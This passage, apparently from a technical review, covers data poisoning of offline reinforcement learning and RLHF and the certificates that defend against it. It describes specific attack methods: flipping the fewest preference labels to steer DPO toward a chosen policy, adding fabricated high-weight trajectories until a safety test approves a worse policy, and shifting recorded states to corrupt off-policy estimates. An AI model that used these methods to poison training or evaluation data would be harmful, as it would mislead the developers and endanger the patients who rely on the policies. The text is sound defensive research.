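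The learner makes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate policy's overall return instead of penalizing each state and action. A penalty for each state and action would have to allow for every feature that might matter, which would make it so large that the guarantee would be vacuous. The squared error of the learner's most accurate regression method grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, but that method is too slow to use in general. The squared error of the fast alternative grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$, so 1% poisoning contributes an error of order 0.1 instead of 0.01.

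The gap between $\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$ under partial coverage remains open. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) find the same split for several agents that learn together. Their bound is almost proportional to $\epsilon$ when the data cover every direction, and proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ when the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it. Nobody has shown whether poor coverage makes the square root unavoidable or whether better algorithms could remove it.

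### A rate is not a number

The table lists the corruption terms, omitting constants, logarithms and the error that would exist without an attack. Returns are at most $H$ in the rows with $\epsilon$ and at most 1 in the others.

| Learner | Coverage | Guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regression | Every direction | $H^3d\epsilon$ | $Hd\epsilon$ |
| Robust regression with a penalty | One good policy | $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\epsilon}$ | $Hd\epsilon$ |
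| Weighted regression, linear case | Every direction | $d\zeta/n$ | $d\zeta/n$ |
| Weighted model fitting | Every direction | $HC/(Tc)$ | $C/(Tc)$ |

These formulas describe how the loss grows, but they don't give its size for a particular policy. In the example with 20 pairs, ten steps and 1% poisoning, $H^3d\epsilon$ is 200, although no policy can earn more than 10. If the unspecified constant were 1, the guarantee would be informative only for poisoning below 0.05%. A developer would also need to know the coverage of a clean log that nobody has, and confirm that the environment is linear in the chosen features.

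Even if all of these were known, the result would be a gap from the best possible return, which is usually unknown too. COPA and private training produce actual numbers because they start from votes or returns that the developer can measure. They also let a developer compute certificates for many poisoning sizes after training, whereas a pessimistic learner must fix $\epsilon$ beforehand.

The robust learners' guarantees apply directly to the policy trained on the poisoned log and compare it with the best policy in the real environment. In practice, this helps a developer who has only the received log, because the guarantees don't require knowing what training on clean data would have produced.

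### What the lower bound means for a certificate

A return certificate limits the drop from the clean policy's return $J(\pi)$ to the poisoned policy's return $J(\tilde\pi)$. This drop is one part of the suboptimality gap:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]+\big[J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The minimax bound applies to the sum, so it doesn't by itself force the drop to be large. A learner that ignores the log and always takes the common action can't be poisoned at all. Its certificate would be perfect, but its entire loss would already be present with clean data.

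The earlier example shows the trade-off. Suppose the rare action really earns 0.4. A learner that always picks the action with the higher average chooses the common action on clean data and earns 5. The attack makes it switch to the rare action and earn 4, so no valid certificate for this learner against 1% poisoning can promise more than 4. A more cautious learner, which chooses the rare action only if its average is at least 0.2 higher, still earns 5 under attack. But if the rare action really earns 0.6, the cautious learner still picks the common action on clean data and earns 5 instead of 6.

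Because the genuine and poisoned logs are identical, any learner trains the same policy in both cases, and its losses in the two cases add up to at least $SAH\epsilon/2$. A learner that finds the best policy from every clean log loses nothing when the records are genuine, so poisoning can make it lose at least $SAH\epsilon/2$. No certificate for such a learner can guarantee a smaller drop in every environment.

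A computed certificate can guarantee a smaller drop in some environments, because the minimax bound describes the hardest one. If the rare action really earns 0.1, the same attack raises its average only to 0.3, and the learner still prefers the common action.

This explains how Liu and colleagues could certify more than half the clean return on HalfCheetah with 10% of the trajectories poisoned. In the worst case, that much poisoning can make an environment with only ten state-action pairs impossible to learn. But private training prevents a policy from relying on a handful of records. If a high return depended on a few rare records, the privately trained policy would have missed them even on clean data, and the certificate would have started from a much lower return.

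## Guarantees when only rewards or preference labels are altered

Limiting an attacker to changing rewards doesn't by itself make poisoning less harmful. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' lower bound changes only rewards, yet causes every learner a loss that grows with the number of state-action pairs. Better guarantees need a further assumption about either the attacker's goal or the environment.

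### An attacker who does no more than necessary

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, put no limit on the size of the attack. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the reward function that will get the learner to adopt the attacker's chosen policy. The defender can then work backwards from the altered rewards to the possible true ones.

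Suppose drug A works for 80% of patients and drug B for 40%, and an attacker wants doctors to choose B. To be safe, the attacker makes B look 10 points better than A. The smallest change in Euclidean distance that does this lowers A to 55% and raises B to 65%, a distance of about 35. Changing only one of the two rates would take a distance of 50.

The defender sees 55 and 65. An attack of this kind takes as much from A as it adds to B, so the true rates are $55+x$ and $65-x$ for some unknown $x\ge0$. Choosing A with probability $p$ therefore cures, on average,

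$$65-10p+x(2p-1)$$

percent of patients. If $p$ is below one half, a large $x$ makes this very low. If $p$ is one half or more, the worst case is $x=0$, where a smaller $p$ is better. The best choice is to toss a coin, which cures 60% whatever $x$ is. Doctors who believed the records would cure 40%.

With more than two actions and a single state, the defence chooses at random among the attacker's target action and every action whose reward is lower by exactly the margin. Gaps of exactly this size reveal the attack, because an attacker who changes the data as little as possible lowers a competing action's reward only until the gap reaches the margin. In an example with seven actions, the attack changes three rewards and the defence reduces the loss from 7 to about 2.7.

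### The general problem and its guarantee

In longer problems, Banihashem and colleagues measure a policy by its *score* $\rho$, the expected discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Let $R$ be the true reward function, $\hat R$ the altered one and $\pi^\dagger$ the attacker's target policy. The attacker finds the $\hat R$ closest to $R$ for which

$$\rho(\pi^\dagger,\hat R)\ge\rho(\pi,\hat R)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every other deterministic policy }\pi.$$

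The defender solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R}\ \rho(\pi,R)\quad\text{over every }R\text{ that the attack would turn into }\hat R.$$

This looks hard, but the possible reward functions have a simple form. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that a policy's score is the sum of these shares times the rewards. Let $\pi^\dagger_{s,a}$ be the target policy with its action in state $s$ replaced by $a$, and let $\Theta$ contain the pairs for which this replacement lowers the score under $\hat R$ by exactly $\epsilon$. Then the true reward function must be

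$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge0.$$

Because the defender doesn't know the numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$, which could be very large, the solution is the policy with the highest score under $\hat R$ among those for which no term in this sum can lower the score. Finding it means solving a linear programme with one variable per state-action pair, so a model the size of the diuretic ward's would need only 120 variables.

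Since undoing the attack can't lower the defended policy's score, its true score is at least its score under the altered rewards. A developer who knows the transition probabilities can therefore compute a return certificate from the received reward function. Certificates from COPA and private training, by contrast, must be computed from the return of a clean policy. In a test with four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34 and the attacker's target policy had −0.42. The defended policy scored 0.03 under both the altered and the true rewards, so the guarantee was exact in this test.

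The 2021 version also compares the defended policy with the attacker's. Let $L^\dagger$ be the target policy's true loss relative to the best policy, and $\hat L$ the score that the defence gives up under the altered rewards. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defended policy's true loss is at most

$$\max\Big\{\hat L,\ \tfrac12\big(L^\dagger+\epsilon\big)+\hat L-\epsilon\Big\}.$$

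With the two drugs, $L^\dagger$ is 40, $\hat L$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 10, so the limit is 20, which equals the loss from the coin toss. A weaker version of this limit holds when changing one action hardly affects how often the agent visits each state. In some other environments, the defended policy can do arbitrarily worse than the attacker's target, although its certificate remains valid.

### When the attacker or the environment doesn't fit

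The next table shows what happens to the two-drug defence if the attacker behaves differently. The true rates are always 80 and 40, and the defender allows for margins of up to 10 points.

| Attack | Rates the defender sees (A, B) | Defender's choice | Promised cure rate | True cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, margin 10 | 55, 65 | Coin toss | 60 | 60 |
| Smallest change, margin 20 | 50, 70 | B | 70 | 40 |
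| Raises B only, margin 10 | 80, 90 | Coin toss | 85 | 60 |

In the second row, a 20% larger change to each rate defeats the defence completely, because the gap looks too wide for an attacker to have caused. Allowing for any margin would prevent this, but fewer patients would be cured when nobody has attacked. If 55 and 65 are the true rates, the coin toss cures 60% of patients when B would have cured 65%. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) lets a defender tune the defence over $T$ rounds against an adaptive attacker. The defender's total shortfall against always using the best setting grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Training once from a fixed log doesn't provide these rounds of tuning.

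The attacker in the third row breaks the guarantee but is still economical in one sense. Raising B by 50 points costs the same as moving each rate by 25 if the cost is the sum of the changes. The certificate therefore depends on knowing how the attacker measures cost. The 2023 version of Banihashem and colleagues' paper works out what a defender can do with less knowledge:

- If the attacker minimises some unknown $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$ (a family that includes both the sum of changes and Euclidean distance), a policy that never takes the target's actions has a true score at least as high as its altered one. Always choosing drug A would be such a policy. Finding the best defence is NP-hard.
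- If the attacker cares only about the largest single change, some problems allow no guarantee, because smaller changes elsewhere are free.
- If the cost could be anything, no guarantee is possible.

The defence also needs the true transition probabilities. Without them, the defender can't compute the shares $\psi$, and so can't tell which actions trail by exactly the margin. An offline learner would have to estimate the probabilities from the log, and estimation errors would turn exact ties into approximate ones. Banihashem and colleagues tested a similar problem by adding random noise to rewards after the attack. In two small navigation tasks, the defence still scored higher than no defence, but it missed some of the ties and its score fell. Accepting approximate ties helped under noise, though it can lower the score without noise. Banihashem and colleagues leave to future work the cases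 where transitions are unknown or the problem is too large for a table.

### Environments that resist a target policy

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, instead ask in which environments an attacker can impose a chosen policy with little total change to the rewards. Their learner is online and acts for $T$ episodes in a linear decision process. The attacker sees each reward and may replace it before the learner receives it. A successful attack must make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the sum of all the changes grows more slowly than $T$.

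Such attacks are possible because the attacker needs to alter a reward only when the learner chooses something other than the attacker's target. Suppose the target is drug B. The attacker reports a poor result whenever the learner tries drug A and does nothing when it chooses B. A good learner soon stops trying an option that looks worse. If it tries A about $\sqrt T$ times in $T$ episodes, the attacker intervenes 100 times in 10,000 episodes but only 1,000 times in a million.

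A convex programme determines whether this can work. It finds the false reward parameters that maximise $\epsilon$, the advantage of the target's action over every other action in every state the target policy visits. The parameters must leave the rewards of the target's own actions unchanged and stay within a fixed size. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, a small amount of corruption lets the attacker steer any learner whose average loss per episode shrinks to zero. If it is zero or negative, forcing the target policy on at least one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, requires an amount of corruption proportional to $T$.

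Some environments can resist reward poisoning. Suppose a drug has three equally spaced doses and the learner models benefit as a straight-line function of dose. The medium dose's estimated benefit is then always the average of the other two, so no false rewards can make it look better than both, and the largest $\epsilon$ is zero. An attacker who wants the high dose chosen only has to tilt the line. If the learner instead kept a separate average for each dose, an attacker could make the medium dose look best by making the low and high doses look bad. Resistance therefore depends on how the learner represents the environment and on which policy the attacker targets.

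Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, Mountain-Car and Pendulum. These tasks aren't linear, so they trained a network to find an approximately linear description of each. Because training is random, different runs on the same task produced some descriptions that the programme classed as vulnerable and others as robust. They collected 100 of each kind per task and attacked learners for up to 20,000 episodes. The attack imposed the target policy 97% to 100% of the time in the vulnerable cases and failed to do so 88% to 93% of the time in the robust cases. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the original, non-linear tasks.

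This kind of robustness is quite different from a return certificate. It means that one attack will require a lot of tampering in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum return against an attacker with a stated budget. An attacker who can't impose one harmful policy may be able to impose another, or may only want to lower the return.

The online distinction between small and large attacks also disappears offline, because the log is fixed and the attacker can't wait for the learner to choose drug A less often. If half the records concern drug A, making it look worse than B requires a total change proportional to the size of the log. Every such attack is therefore large by the online definition, even though it may require changing only a small percentage of the log.

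### Rewards learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), nobody records a reward. People compare two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and say which is better. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that they prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the unknown rewards. The developer fits a reward function to the recorded preferences and trains a policy to maximise it. An attacker can corrupt the reward function by flipping preferences.

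Small changes to the labels can hide large differences in reward. Suppose one answer wins 99% of recorded comparisons with another, and an attacker may have flipped 1% of the labels. The true rate could be 98%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 3.9, or 100%, which corresponds to an infinite one. The theory therefore assumes bounded rewards. Even with this assumption, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) gives bounds on lost return that contain a factor of $2+e^{B}+e^{-B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward parameters. This factor is about 5 for $B=1$ and 150 for $B=5$.

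Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved the first return bounds for this setting. Their attacker may alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons, including the trajectories. The learner alternates between selecting the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of comparisons that best agree with its reward function and refitting the function to them. If the log doesn't cover everything, the learner keeps a set of plausible reward functions and plans for an unfavourable one, using a robust offline method such as Zhang and colleagues'.

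Zhou, Wu and Orabona study problems with a single decision, such as choosing an answer to a prompt, where the attacker can inspect the data but change only the labels. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, study an even weaker attacker, whose corrupted labels are selected at random. The table shows how the lost return depends on the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$, omitting all other factors.

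| Bound | What the attacker alters | Coverage | Dependence on $\epsilon$ | Value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and trajectories | Every direction | $\epsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\epsilon)}}$ | 0.086 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and trajectories | One good policy | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and trajectories | One good policy, with a further condition | $\sqrt\epsilon$ | 0.1 |
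| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | Chosen labels | Every direction | $\epsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | Chosen labels | One good policy | $\sqrt\epsilon$ | 0.1 |
| Weng and colleagues | Random labels | One good policy | $\epsilon$ | 0.01 |

Mandal and colleagues describe the first dependence as almost proportional to $\epsilon$. This is true for very small $\epsilon$, but at 1% corruption the dependence is hardly better than a square root. The fourth root arises because the planning method returns only an estimated value for each reward function. The learner has to infer from many such estimates how to change the reward function, and their errors add up. With ten steps and 20 features, the learner would also have to call the planning method about $10^{14}$ times at 1% corruption, ignoring constants. A new planning method that also returns the direction of change removes both problems but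 requires a further coverage condition.

The last two rows bear on whether partial coverage makes the square root unavoidable. Weng and colleagues reanalysed the method from *SquareχPO* (2025), whose original bound on the loss had a square root, and proved a bound proportional to $\epsilon$ instead. However, their attacker can't concentrate bad labels on rare comparisons, so the question remains open for an attacker who can.

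Flipping preference labels at random, with a known probability, protects the privacy of the people who gave them but can make poisoning worse. The learner must magnify the remaining signal to compensate for the flips, by a factor of about 2.2 when the probability is 27%. If the attacker changes labels after the random flips, the learner magnifies those changes too, and Zhou, Wu and Orabona's bound on the resulting loss grows by the same factor. If the attacker changes labels before the flips, the flips dilute the attack as much as the learner magnifies it. Private training adds its noise after the attack and needs no such correction.

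### Steering a language model by flipping labels

Many developers skip the reward function and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answers. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study how an attacker could steer DPO to a chosen policy by flipping the fewest preference labels. They consider log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\psi\cdot\theta}$ for known features $\psi$ and learned parameters $\theta$.

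For these policies, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the attacker can compute the effect of every flip before training starts. Training converges to the target policy if the vectors for the chosen flips sum to the negative of the clean gradient at that policy. Finding vectors with a given sum is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues designed two approximate methods and tested them on artificial data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Success depended heavily on the directions of the available vectors.

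Flipping one preference label can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a DPO parameter. If the gradient on clean data has length $G$ at the target policy, an attacker needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips to produce that policy exactly. With $G=50$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 250 flips. This certificate covers only the target policy and doesn't bound the return of other policies the attacker could produce.

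Later in 2026, the same researchers proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. If at most $K$ labels may be false, the developer discards the $K$ comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most. The attacker can't influence this choice, because the size of the shift doesn't depend on the comparison's current label. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight. Discarding helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact comparisons.

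A proven bound limits how far the trained parameters can end up from those of ordinary DPO on clean data, and a bound on return follows from it. If the parameters differ by at most $D$, a standard inequality shows that the expected reward of an answer differs by at most $D/2$ of the range of possible rewards. A $D$ of 0.1 would guarantee a loss of no more than 5% of that range.

The proved $D$ can easily be too large to be useful. For example, with 10,000 comparisons, 100 possible flips, 20 features, $\beta=0.1$ and a largest shift of 0.1 left after discarding, the theorem can't give a $D$ below about 8, even with the most favourable data. The return bound is already vacuous when $D$ reaches 2. The limit on $D$ is loose because the training loss may be nearly flat in some directions, where a small change in the gradient can move the parameters a long way. Adding a penalty for moving away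 from the starting policy makes the loss less flat and the limit tighter, but it also pulls the policy away from what clean training would have produced.

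## Estimating the clean return that a certificate starts from

The certificates from Wu and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues both start from the clean policy's return, measured in an untampered environment. But people often choose offline learning because they have no such environment. On the diuretic ward, running the 500 test episodes needed for a private-training certificate would mean treating 500 patients with 50 policies trained with random noise, before anyone knew whether those policies were safe.

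*DeepEN* (2025) describes a policy for feeding intensive-care patients that its developers evaluated only on logged records, because experimenting on patients wasn't feasible. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, this is usual, and studies differ widely in how they do the evaluation. A hospital could build a simulator from its own log, but the simulator would reproduce whatever an attacker had written in the log.

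### Learning from what the doctors did

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from data that another policy gathered. The main difficulty is that the log shows what happened under the doctors' decisions, and the new policy would often have decided differently. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by counting a trajectory more heavily if the new policy $\pi$ would have produced it more often than the doctors' policy $\pi_b$ did. The weight of a trajectory is

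$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of weight times return over the log. If the doctors sometimes take every action that the new policy might take, this estimate is right on average.

Suppose the new policy is deterministic and the doctors make the same choice as the policy with probability 2/3 each day. Each day of agreement multiplies a stay's weight by 1.5, and a single disagreement makes it zero. A stay that matches the policy every day has a weight of 25.6 after eight days and 3,325 after 20. The weight has mean 1 for any horizon $H$, but its variance is $1.5^H-1$, which grows exponentially with $H$.

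The number of useful records shrinks just as fast. If the ward's log held 29,765 stays of eight days each, about 1,161 would match the new policy every day. With 20-day stays, only about nine would.

Other methods avoid the product of ratios by fitting a value function to the log, which works only if the fitted function is accurate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports that returns read directly from learned action values were 5 to 131 times too high on 44,894 real patient trajectories. *Doubly robust* methods correct fitted values with importance weights. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four modern estimators, two of them doubly robust, on sepsis treatment policies and concluded that all four were unreliable for that problem.

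### The price of a guaranteed lower bound

A certificate needs a lower bound on the clean return, so an estimate that is right on average isn't enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute such a bound using importance weights. Their test problem was a 20-step version of Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

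Their solution was to cap every weighted return at some number $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the return. If $\bar Y$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of $n$ capped values, then with a probability of at least $1-\eta$

$$J(\pi)\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\eta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\eta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap discards too much of the return. Thomas and colleagues chose the cap using 5% of the trajectories and computed the bound from the rest. In Mountain Car, the best cap was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

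On the ward, suppose 95% of patients would survive under the new policy, and the hospital has a second log of 29,765 eight-day stays that played no part in training. The formula then typically gives a 95%-confidence lower bound of 87% on the survival rate. If the stays last 20 days instead, no cap gives a bound above zero. In a simulation of online advertising, also with 20 steps, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million trajectories to prove that a new policy would get more clicks than the old one.

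Practitioners often accept weaker guarantees. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict confidence intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses a normal approximation instead. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), resampling the log to approximate the bound can cut the data needed by a factor of ten. With either method, the stated confidence is only approximate, and so is the confidence of any certificate built on it. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds all the value functions that are consistent with the log at a chosen confidence level and takes the lowest return that any of them implies, without using importance weights.

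### Poisoning the estimate

All of these bounds assume that the log is genuine. Suppose an attacker wants the hospital to approve a policy under which half the patients would die. The attacker adds 298 invented stays, 1% of the log, in which the doctors do exactly what the policy recommends and the patient survives. With eight-day stays, this raises the survival rate among matching stays from 50% to 60%. With 20-day stays, only about nine genuine stays match, so the estimated survival rate rises to 99%. Long horizons therefore help the attacker, because fewer genuine stays match the policy but the attacker can still invent ones that do.

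Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied this attack in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They attacked a safety test that approves a new policy only if the lower bound on its return exceeds the old policy's return. They used a small navigation task and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 1,500 genuine trajectories in each. In the diabetes task, the new policy had a return of 0.145, compared with 0.218 for the old one. The attacker invented a trajectory with the highest possible weight and return, and added copies of it until the test approved the worse policy.

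One copy was enough in both tasks when the test used *normalised* weights, meaning weights divided by their total. Without normalisation, the attacker needed 49 copies. Ozisik and Thomas warn that this doesn't make the unnormalised estimate safer. Its lower bound has further to rise to reach the approval level because the estimate is less accurate.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker attacker, who slightly shifts the recorded states but not the actions or rewards. This still changes the importance weights, because the evaluator usually has to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the log. Changing a patient's recorded state can make the treatment they received look like one that doctors rarely choose in that state, which raises the weight.

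The attacker knows the log, the policy and the evaluation method. For each record, the attacker calculates how sensitive the final estimate is to changes in that record, including the effect of refitting the evaluator's models. The attacker then picks the records with the most influence and moves each one as far as the limit allows in the most damaging direction.

Lobo and colleagues attacked five estimators on simulated cancer treatment, simulated HIV treatment and three control tasks. They limited each shift to half the typical distance between two logged states. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the typical error, as a percentage of the original estimate.

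| Task | Fitted values | Whole-trajectory weights, normalised | Step-by-step weights | Step-by-step weights, normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | under 0.1 | over 4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | under 0.1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | under 0.1 |

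It isn't clear how much of the data these attacks altered. The paper's introduction attributes errors of more than 340% for HIV and 100% for Mountain Car to changes in 3% to 5% of states, but the caption of the results table gives the share as 1.0, which would mean every state was changed.

Normalised weights usually held up best, perhaps because dividing by the total limits the influence of any one record. But they failed in Mountain Car, where fitted values and the doubly robust method were almost unaffected. No estimator was safe in all five tasks. An evaluator could run several estimators and look for disagreement, but *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that agreement is only a diagnostic because estimators share assumptions, and here they all assume that the log is genuine.

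### Estimators that resist tampering

Ozisik and Thomas also propose a defence called Panacea, which caps the importance weights. The user states how many trajectories may be fake and how far they may raise the lower bound, and Panacea computes the cap. With 1,500 genuine trajectories, ten possible fakes, an allowed rise of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the cap for unnormalised weights is about 15. In the diabetes simulator, with an allowed rise of 0.01, the attacker needed 65 fakes instead of one to defeat the normalised test.

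Capping can't rescue the evaluation of 20-day stays, where each of the nine genuine matches has a weight of 3,325. A cap of 15 would remove more than 99% of the evidence about the policy. The same problem affects the estimator in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), which replaces the average of the weighted returns $z_i$ with

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda z_i}\Big),\qquad\lambda<0.$$

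Very large values add almost nothing to this sum. If 99 values are 1 and a fake one is 3,325, the ordinary average is 34, but this estimator gives 1.01 at $\lambda=-1$. On the ward, however, the large values are the genuine matches. With eight-day stays and a policy under which everyone survives, the true value is 1, but the estimator gives 0.04. Moving $\lambda$ closer to zero gives genuine large values more influence, but it does the same for fake ones.

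*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) analyses policy evaluation when an attacker can replace a fraction of the rewards with arbitrary values. It gives guarantees for data in which each state depends on the one before, but assumes that the recorded states are genuine.

Differentially private estimators offer more general protection. *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (2016) introduced private algorithms for evaluating a fixed policy, and *Privacy Preserving Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) extended the idea to data from another policy. Privacy makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. Both methods were designed to protect the people in the records, but the argument that bounds a private policy's return under poisoning also bounds the average of a private estimate.

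### When the trained policy can be tested

Some developers do have a safe way to test a policy. Ozisik and Thomas ran their diabetes experiments on an implementation of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. A developer with a simulator like this can run the trained policy in it and measure the return, even if the training data were poisoned. If the policy averages 80 over enough episodes, a certificate that its expected return is at least 50 adds nothing.

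Before such a test, the certificate helps the developer decide how much noise to add to training or how many outside contributors to accept, because it shows how much an attacker could still reduce the return by tampering with the log. It is also useful when a system retrains automatically and deploys the new policy without testing it.

For this purpose the developer needs a log known to be clean, and new honest records count as changes to it. If 1,000 genuine stays arrive next month, a certificate of size 200 for the old log doesn't cover the enlarged one. The developer has to check the new records and recompute the certificate.

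### Arguing back from a suspect log

A hospital that suspects past tampering has only the poisoned log $\tilde D$ and wants to know about the clean log $D$. It can use $\tilde D$ to draw conclusions about $D$ because the privacy guarantee is symmetric and holds for any two logs within $r$ changes of each other, whichever one is clean.

Suppose the hospital trains privately on the suspect log and can test the resulting policies safely, and that on average 10% of patients die under them. For an attack of the suspected size, let $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$. Mortality under clean training, $m$, then satisfies

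$$e^{-0.5}(10\%-0.1\%)\le m\le e^{0.5}\times10\%+0.1\%,$$

so it lies between 6.0% and 16.6%. The lower limit is the useful one. Poisoning can't have raised mortality by more than four percentage points, so restoring the original records and retraining can't save more than four patients in a hundred. The upper limit describes the policy that clean training would have produced, and it would be a mistake to read it as a guarantee for the hospital's own policy, whose mortality the test has already shown to be 10%.

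The voting method allows a similar argument in a deterministic simulator. If a search starts from the votes of policies trained on the suspect log, its tree also contains the path of the clean policy. The highest return in the tree is therefore an upper bound on what the clean policy would have earned, provided the search doesn't prune any branches.

Without a safe test, the hospital has to estimate mortality from the suspect log as well. Suppose training and evaluation together are private with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the estimates average 10%. On the clean log, the estimates would have averaged at most 16.6%. If the method doesn't understate mortality on clean data, that is also a limit on mortality under clean training. The hospital's own policy comes from the poisoned log, so the bound has to allow for the attack a second time:

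$$1.65\times16.6\%+0.1\%\approx27.4\%.$$

An estimate of 10% thus supports a guarantee of only 27.4%, and only if the attack was no larger than the hospital assumed.

The hospital could instead check some records against an independent source, such as paper charts, and evaluate the policy only on those. It would then not need to limit the poisoning of the training data or train privately, but it would need many verified records. With 3,000 verified eight-day stays, the formula from Thomas and colleagues would typically prove only that at least about 64% of patients survive under a policy whose true survival rate is 95%.
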